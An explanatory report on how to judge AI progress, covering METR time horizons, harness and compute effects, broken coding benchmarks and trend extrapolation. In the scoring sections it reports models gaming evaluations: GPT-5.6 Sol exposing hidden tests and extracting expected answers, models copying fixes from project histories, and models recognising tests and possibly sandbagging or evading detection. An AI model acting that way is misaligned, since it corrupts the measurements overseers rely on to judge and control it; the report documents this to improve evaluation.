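# Judging AI by what it can do now and by where it is heading

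## Two ways to judge AI, and how each goes wrong

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Some make a present-capability judgement, based only on what existing systems have shown they can do. Others make a projection, which is a claim about later systems based on present evidence and stated assumptions. A hospital manager deciding whether software may draft discharge letters this week needs a present-capability judgement. A legislator writing a law that takes effect in 2028 has to project, because many of the systems the law will cover do not exist yet.

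The two ways of judging AI can lead to very different conclusions, as they did in late 2026. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected the reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, now expected an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems improving their successors faster and faster) in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Most people who worry about such risks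 still thought they were years away. Critics complained that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders could not check the current progress on which everyone was basing their forecasts. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is also alarmed, asked for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. The set of models that qualify changes quickly. In *AI #197*, a December 2026 instalment of his running survey of AI news, Zvi Mowshowitz named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest.

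A model by itself takes in text or images and produces text or images. For longer tasks, developers put it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools (such as a web browser or a way to run code), a memory and repeated attempts. With a harness, the model can work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps and choosing the steps itself. An agent repairing a program might open the files, run the program, try a fix, see it fail and try another. The result of such a trial depends on both the model and the harness.

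A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks share some of the limits of school exams. Examiners prefer questions they can mark, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) that the need to score success mechanically tilts benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from the mess of ordinary work. Like an exam, a benchmark also stops distinguishing between strong candidates once they all get nearly full marks.

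The research group Epoch AI avoids the problem of models reaching full marks with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI borrowed part of the statistics from educational testing, where examiners had to compare students who had sat different papers. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks. The score has no natural unit, so to interpret it a reader has to convert it into expected results on particular benchmarks, using curves that Epoch AI publishes.

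Hours of work are easier to grasp than benchmark scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, proposed the time horizon because "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear." A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The paper put the 50% horizon of the then-leading models at around 110 minutes and estimated that the figure had doubled about every seven months (the doubling time) since 2019.

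The measure invites misreading, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several things it does not mean:

- A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. On tasks it completes, an agent is typically several times faster than a person.
- It does not cover everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
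- The person in the comparison is someone new to the project, such as a fresh hire or a contractor. An employee who knows the code would often need less time.
- A 50% success rate is not a coin toss on every task. An agent running the model GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was erratic on the rest.

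### One result, two readings

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often coding agents finished the company's own research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

Someone judging AI by what it can do now sees an agent that fails about two times in three. A researcher who gives it a day's work will probably have to step in. A careful judge would also consider the kind of work, because success rates vary widely. Across OpenAI's kinds of task, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. It is fair to conclude that agents shouldn't be left alone with a day-long task, especially writing that software, but not that AI can't do research.

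This judgement leaves out the 13%. A researcher who gave up on agents for day-long tasks in March was right at the time, but by October the success rate was more than two and a half times as high, and the researcher needed to reconsider.

Someone who extrapolates extends a measured trend past its last data point. The rate rose by 22 percentage points in seven months, or about three a month. If it keeps rising in a straight line, agents pass 50% around March 2027 and 80% around the end of that year. These dates come from rough arithmetic, not from an OpenAI forecast. The same line passes 100% in the summer of 2028, which is impossible, so the rate must stop following it by then.

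More importantly, the two percentages don't show why the figure rose. Better models, a better harness, or researchers learning which jobs are worth handing over could each have raised it, though gains from that learning will eventually run out. The percentages also don't show how much each contributed, or whether the tasks agents still fail are slightly harder than the ones they now complete or hard in a different way.

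The 35% figure is a decent guide to what to delegate this week, and the trend is some guide to what to prepare for next year. People go wrong when they use either one for the other's purpose.

### Empiricists and extrapolators

The names for the two camps come from *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In this report, an empiricist gives most weight to the record of existing systems, and an extrapolator gives most weight to where the measured trends lead. Hammond leans towards extrapolation. He calls the habit of underestimating AI progress "exponential blindness" and compares people who dismissed language models in 2022 to beachgoers who ignored the sea drawing back before a tsunami. Scott Alexander takes the same side in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He grants that exponential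 growth always flattens eventually into an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, but denies that it tends to flatten at the moment someone is analysing it.

In November 2026, Naam called for a shift "from being AI theorists to being AI empiricists". He argued that AI companies now publish records of real work, and that these look far less impressive than the well-known graphs. In May of that year, Gary Marcus had objected to the excitement over a new METR chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that software tasks are not general intelligence.

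The labels fit loosely. Naam also considers rates of change, arguing in part that performance on real tasks is growing more slowly than the forecasts require, and extrapolators start from measurements. Much of the disagreement is about which measurements to start from and how much one can assume about the months after the latest measurement. Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, belongs to neither camp because he prefers to reason from the inherent difficulty of tasks rather than from present abilities or their growth.

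### Three distortions

Arguments about AI keep running into the same three mistakes, and both camps make them.

**One mistake is to treat the present as fixed.** The crude form is to list what AI cannot do and reason as if the list were permanent. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who confines future AI to a set list of abilities "is reasoning from a bad premise." The subtler form is to accept the past growth but assume, without giving a reason, that it is about to stop. Astral Codex Ten describes how United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and how energy forecasters kept predicting the same of new solar installations. In early 2026 a University of Pennsylvania team fitted METR's data with a curve close to its plateau. On the day their paper came out, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that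 stayed on the old exponential trend.

Alexander picked those cases to make his point, and one could also collect counterexamples. His own essay includes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. New models that beat a predicted plateau show that the prediction was wrong, but a plateau could still come later. Forecasting a slowdown is therefore a distortion only when the forecaster can't explain what would cause it.

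**Treating a projected ability as if it existed already.** Naam recounts that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, posted a chart that put the length of tasks the most powerful available models can complete alone at 30 to 40 hours. Todd calculated the figure from Anthropic's internal capability index and presented it as an estimate. METR warns that its task suite gives unreliable readings above 16 hours. A reader who repeats "AI can now do 35-hour tasks" is presenting a calculated estimate as an observed result.

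People make a milder form of the mistake when they take a chart of measured results to show a wider ability than anyone tested. The May chart put one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours. Marcus rightly pointed out that this does not show the model can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours. He suggested testing whether it can watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. The chart's limits are not evidence for or against models passing that test in a year.

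One mistake is to apply a description of today's AI systems to later ones without checking that it still fits. Erdil writes that the dominant AI methods between 2012 and 2019 were good at prediction, and economists began calling AI systems "prediction machines". The phrase fit the systems of the time, but economists also used it to work out what AI would make cheap in future, and it left them unprepared for systems that write prose and code. Erdil thinks the term "generative AI" is now causing the same problem by encouraging people to picture future AI as cheaper, better versions of today's chatbots and image generators. Even someone who expects very fast progress can make this mistake by expecting the same kinds of systems to get much better. The word "tool" deserves the same suspicion because it describes something that acts only as its user directs, and it already fits poorly with agents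 that choose their own steps.

### Why neither standpoint can be dropped

Judging AI by its present capabilities avoids forecasting only when a decision's effects are over before the systems change. A university that sets its examination rules for the next academic year according to what chatbots can do this autumn is forecasting that nothing relevant will change in the meantime. In the OpenAI example, the equivalent forecast is that the figure will stay at 35%, right after it moved by 22 points in seven months. Progress might stall like that, but "no change" is as definite an assumption as any growth rate and needs just as much justification.

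In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He therefore thinks a plan that needs more time than that is a bad one, and so is a plan that relies on it happening in 2027 and has no fallback if it takes longer. He admits that he has seen no plan likely to make things go well if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives that soon.

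Extrapolators also need the empiricists' work, because every projection starts from some reading of the present, and that reading is getting less certain. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in the rest of its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure." *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a second-hand summary of press coverage, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that when METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

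Someone who starts from the checkable coding tasks and someone who starts from the test designs will therefore make different predictions for next year, even if they agree on the growth rate. If time horizons double every four months, a tenfold error in the starting value equals a little over three doublings, which shifts every later date on the curve by about thirteen months.

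## What a test of a present system shows

The measured value at the start of a projection depends on much more than the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark score as

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, which nobody can observe directly. The tester chooses p (the prompts and harness), r (the computing budget) and j (the judge or scoring procedure). The function h depends on the benchmark and its version, and ε is random error. Costa doesn't fit the equation to data, but uses it to keep track of what could affect Y. If Y goes up between two years, the cause could be θ or any of the other terms.

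Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance. It can involve rewording a prompt, building a better harness, using more computing power or training the model further.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

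The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. In this harness, a model keeps only the notes it wrote between one move and the next. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
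|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores also come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less ($17,332 against $26,098).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the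 higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

The two harnesses suit different purposes, and neither gives the "true" score. Comparing models from several companies requires the Standard harness, because it tests them all the same way. The other column is better for judging what Astra can do as a product, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

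### The compute budget

Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and a tester has to decide how many to pay for before calling an attempt a failure. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, raised that limit on seven benchmarks, in most cases far beyond the usual level.

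On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has hard academic questions from many fields, rose by an average of 11.9 points. Both averages have wide margins (about ±11 and ±10 points), and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Scores on other benchmarks barely changed. They rose 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test already run with a generous budget, when that budget nearly doubled. They also rose only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test usually run with a very small budget.

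Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving as the budget grew. If testers keep the budget low every year, they may underrate the newest models most, which would make progress look slower than it is.

### The tasks

Benchmarks in the SWE-bench family use real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. The model gets the description and the code from before the change, and has to write the change. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests. The project's developers usually wrote those tests to check their own solution, and a different solution can be just as good.

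OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were the ones that o3, an older OpenAI model, hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails.

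The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard cases, so it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and much of that slowdown may have come from the test rather than from AI itself.

OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, and a few months later it audited that benchmark too. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

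Overly strict tests and vague descriptions lower scores by failing good solutions, while tests that check too little raise scores by passing incomplete ones. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, yet the best one scored 80.3%. So models are passing some of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests are lax, or because the models guessed or remembered a detail the description left out.

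### The scoring rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more than any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model included code for exposing the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

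METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

- Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the 11.3-hour figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but that figure treats every task the model cheated on as one it couldn't have done honestly. The 270-hour figure counts those attempts as successes, even though the model didn't do the work. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of that estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

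METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and the highest is well beyond the range where METR trusts its task suite. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the best existing ones. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. That seems reasonable, but it means METR's assessment of the model depended partly on the trend. A forecaster who then cites that assessment as new evidence for the trend is counting the same evidence twice.

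### What successes and failures prove

If a model solves a sound task without cheating, it can do that task in at least one setup. A failure shows only that the model didn't do the task in the setup tested. To show that it can't do the task, a tester would have to rule out every other prompt, harness and budget. A sound score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with better elicitation, and McFadyen and colleagues present their own results that way.

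GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns unfamiliar games, was 7.8%. Changing two settings showed that the model was better at this than the score suggested.

A failure is still evidence of a model's limits, and it is stronger evidence when the testers have tried harder to get the model to succeed. HealthBench scores hardly changed when the token budget grew about 600-fold, so there is reason to doubt that extra tokens alone would help there, though a different harness might. A quick trial with one prompt and a small budget supports almost no conclusion about what a model can't do.

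Successes, too, hold only for the conditions of the test. In the AI Security Institute experiments, letting models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 9.3 points when they got no feedback and 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give that feedback. One success could also be luck, so the researchers counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two of five runs.

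A model's successes also don't show where its ability ends. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the confidence interval for its ability ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### What weakens a success

AI models train on public text and code, which can include the solutions to a benchmark. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to produce details of the fix, including the line numbers. Succeeding from memory shows a real ability, but not the one the test is meant to measure.

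A model can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The company blog Hyrax (2026) reports an audit by Cursor, which makes AI coding software. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had found the existing fix, in the project's history or on the web, in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

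The drop is smaller than the 63% suggests. Those lookups account for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them lowered it by only 14. If nothing else changed between the runs, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking. So a success that relied on a lookup isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability, even though it is poor evidence that the model has it. The same applies to runs that METR counts as failures because the model cheated.

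**Selective reporting.** OpenAI launched Astra with the 99.9% figure, which it described as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. News coverage widely compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch story made the comparison without this caveat. On the Standard harness, the increase was still large, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

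Outside testers also work under the developers' terms. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

**Models that recognise a test.** METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently when tested. It might take more care, look for the grader's weak points, or perform below its ability if a high score would lead to restrictions. A larger testing budget doesn't solve this problem, which makes a low score even weaker evidence that an ability is absent. Good conduct during a test also becomes weaker evidence of good conduct in ordinary use. METR worries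 that a future model with fewer visible faults may have learned to avoid detection.

### Released and internal models

All of these cases concern models that outsiders could test or read about at around the time of release. AI companies have newer ones. METR's November study of Anthropic covered three unreleased models, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training the earliest of them in July. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes all three as better than any model the public has seen. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

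When METR published its report on 5 November, the July model was at least three months old and still internal. If abilities double every four months, a lag of at least three months covers most of a doubling. Someone who judges "AI today" by the best public chatbot is therefore judging an earlier stage of the technology.

The lag can also hide a change of pace. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos, but that this account fails once the internal models are included. A company that holds its models back for longer will also appear to slow down, even if its research doesn't. Outsiders can do little about either problem because they can't run the internal models, and the scores they see come largely from the company that built the models.

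### An audit of the forecasting record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. The resulting preprint instead audits the record of 62 AI systems and 144 dated events, such as model releases, test results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026.

Many forecasts relate ability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. To check such a relationship, a forecaster needs measures of both for the same systems. Costa found both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven of the 62 systems. The 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, all had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026. These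 gaps follow from what companies choose to disclose, and they are worst for the newest commercial models.

Benchmarks also change, and old scores aren't always comparable with new ones. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon suite with version 1.1, and seven systems had results on both. Costa plotted the new scores against the old on logarithmic scales and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every score by the same factor without changing the growth rate. At 1.206, an eightfold improvement on the old version becomes about a twelvefold improvement on the new one. Joining the two series could therefore account for part of an apparent acceleration.

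For another pair of tests, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope ran from 0.976 to 1.984 depending on which mathematical scale Costa used. With so few shared systems, the comparisons can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more.

The record also depends heavily on one organisation. METR's time horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%). These results share tasks, methods and model-fitting choices, so a flaw in any of these could affect all 52. By a standard measure, the record is more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half the results.

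That last finding partly reflects how Costa built the sample, which favoured the records needed for a study of compute and ability. The paper says that its percentages describe this record and not the whole field. The seven-system comparison also treats the old scores as exact, although they too have large errors. The shortage of systems with both figures is harder to attribute to the sample, because a larger one wouldn't reveal compute figures that companies keep private.

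Running the same models on both the old and the new test is a more practical remedy for version changes. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, assuming they were as spread out and as noisy as the existing ones. The need for such checks is growing. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update added tasks much longer than those in the original suite, so anyone who extends the old curve with the new results has another version change to check for distortion.

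## Fitting a trend and extending it

To extrapolate, a forecaster needs measurements of several models on one scale, a curve fitted to them, and some reason to expect the curve to continue. Two scales come up repeatedly in the disputes described so far, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores AI models get on it.

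### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, used 170 tasks of very different lengths. Sixty-six take a person 30 seconds or less, including one that asks which of four files is a shell script, given only their names. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, with a target of 30 times the speed.

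METR needs to know how long each task takes a human. It pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

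An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the curve as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket equals zero and p is 50%. With natural logarithms, the odds of success simplify to (h/t)^β.

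Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86.

| Human time for the task | h/t | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 5 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1/4 | 0.30 to 1 | 23% |
| 8 hours | 1/8 | 0.17 to 1 | 14% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and the slope in the example matches that finding.

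For the trend, METR plots each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits

log h = a + b·d

where d is the date. A straight line for log h means exponential growth in h, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by b. Two models are enough to show the arithmetic. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's newer data. GPT-5 came out 877 days later and has a horizon of 214 minutes, which is 61 times as long. That makes 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. METR's regression does the same job with all the frontier models at once.

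### The 50% bar

These formulas help assess Gary Marcus's objection that 50% is a low bar. If β stays the same from model to model, requiring a higher success rate shortens every horizon by the same factor. At 80% the factor is about 5, or 2.3 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so assuming a constant β seems fair, at least between those two success rates.

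At 99%, the formula gives a factor of about 200. A 16-hour horizon shrinks to less than five minutes, and the delay grows to roughly two and a half years. Marcus is therefore right that the headline figure is a poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised. But the 99% figure is a guess about the far end of the curve, and METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

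### How firm the readings are

METR treats the human times as exact when it fits the curve, but some tasks have only a few successful attempts, and failed attempts are left out of the average. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons changed more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

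This pattern makes sense because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every four months it shifts projected dates by about five months. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check. The analysis is also a blog post, and its author says AI wrote nearly all the code.

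The method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for AI barely increases. Elsewhere the relationship is close to what METR assumes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

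Models crossed that easy stretch after GPT-4, so part of the growth in those years required less improvement than it seemed to. This doesn't explain the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and every model that has since beaten it did so on the harder part of the scale.

### The doubling times

METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting dates when it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The last column shows the newer figures as growth per year.

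| Models released since | Old suite | New suite | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2019 row is nearly the same in both columns partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the other rows, the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR retested fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so it may be measuring a slightly different trend.

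The choice of starting date matters more than the choice of suite. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the same update, treats the post-2024 rate as the relevant one for the near future. It also acknowledges that METR based its first estimate of that faster rate on only six data points, and it predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A more recent starting date keeps old conditions out of the estimate but leaves fewer models to fit. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the period since 2024.

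In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and that the doubling time since 2023 is now about 129 days. The 17% drop in the latest estimate barely changed the slope of the trend. According to Metavert, METR's reviews also found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Such cheating inflates the long end of the scale, and it is also why METR's readings for GPT-5.6 Sol differed so widely.

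### The ceiling of METR's suite

METR has few tasks long enough to set an upper limit on a strong model's time horizon. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. As models approach the top of the range, the estimate of their horizon depends on fewer tasks and on more guesswork about how long they take people to complete.

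METR's time horizon estimates have wide intervals. It gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee points out that nobody can tell from these estimates whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

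METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* places the model at the upper edge of the benchmark's range, so it is safest to read that point as "at least 16 hours". A forecaster can use it as a lower limit, but entering it in a regression as exactly 16 hours will produce the wrong recent slope.

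*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, written outside METR, argued that the suite needed tasks of 16 hours to five days. METR's November update later added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a working week long, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

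Those figures are second-hand, but they fit the older series. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Seven months of growth at that rate would take the horizon to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. The match gives some support to the expectation that exponential growth will continue, but it combines measurements from two different suites, and the times for the longest tasks are again estimates.

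### The distance to a work-month

Kwa and colleagues used a work-month of 167 hours as a milestone. Reaching it from a horizon of 16 hours means multiplying the horizon by 10.4, which takes 3.4 doublings. The table shows how long that takes at each of METR's three doubling times, and how the time changes if the true starting horizon is 8 or 32 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
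|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 390 days | 574 days | 859 days |
| 16 hours | 301 days | 443 days | 663 days |
| 32 hours | 212 days | 312 days | 467 days |

The middle row gives March 2027, July 2027 and March 2028, counting from May 2026. The longest wait in the table is four times the shortest, and every figure uses a published doubling time and a modest error in the starting point. Raising the threshold to 80% adds 2.3 doublings, or 207 to 455 days.

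The press figures for Astra give a date near the early end. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, 2.1 doublings at 3.6 months each would take until the spring of 2027. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had expected the milestone between late 2028 and early 2031. They warned that the growth rate could change and that the results on METR's tasks might not carry over to ordinary work, and both warnings still apply.

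### How the ECI works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind the ECI. They give each AI model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

with the same σ as before. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A benchmark with a high α has tasks of similar difficulty, so scores shoot up once models reach the right level. A low α means that the tasks range from easy to hard and scores rise slowly.

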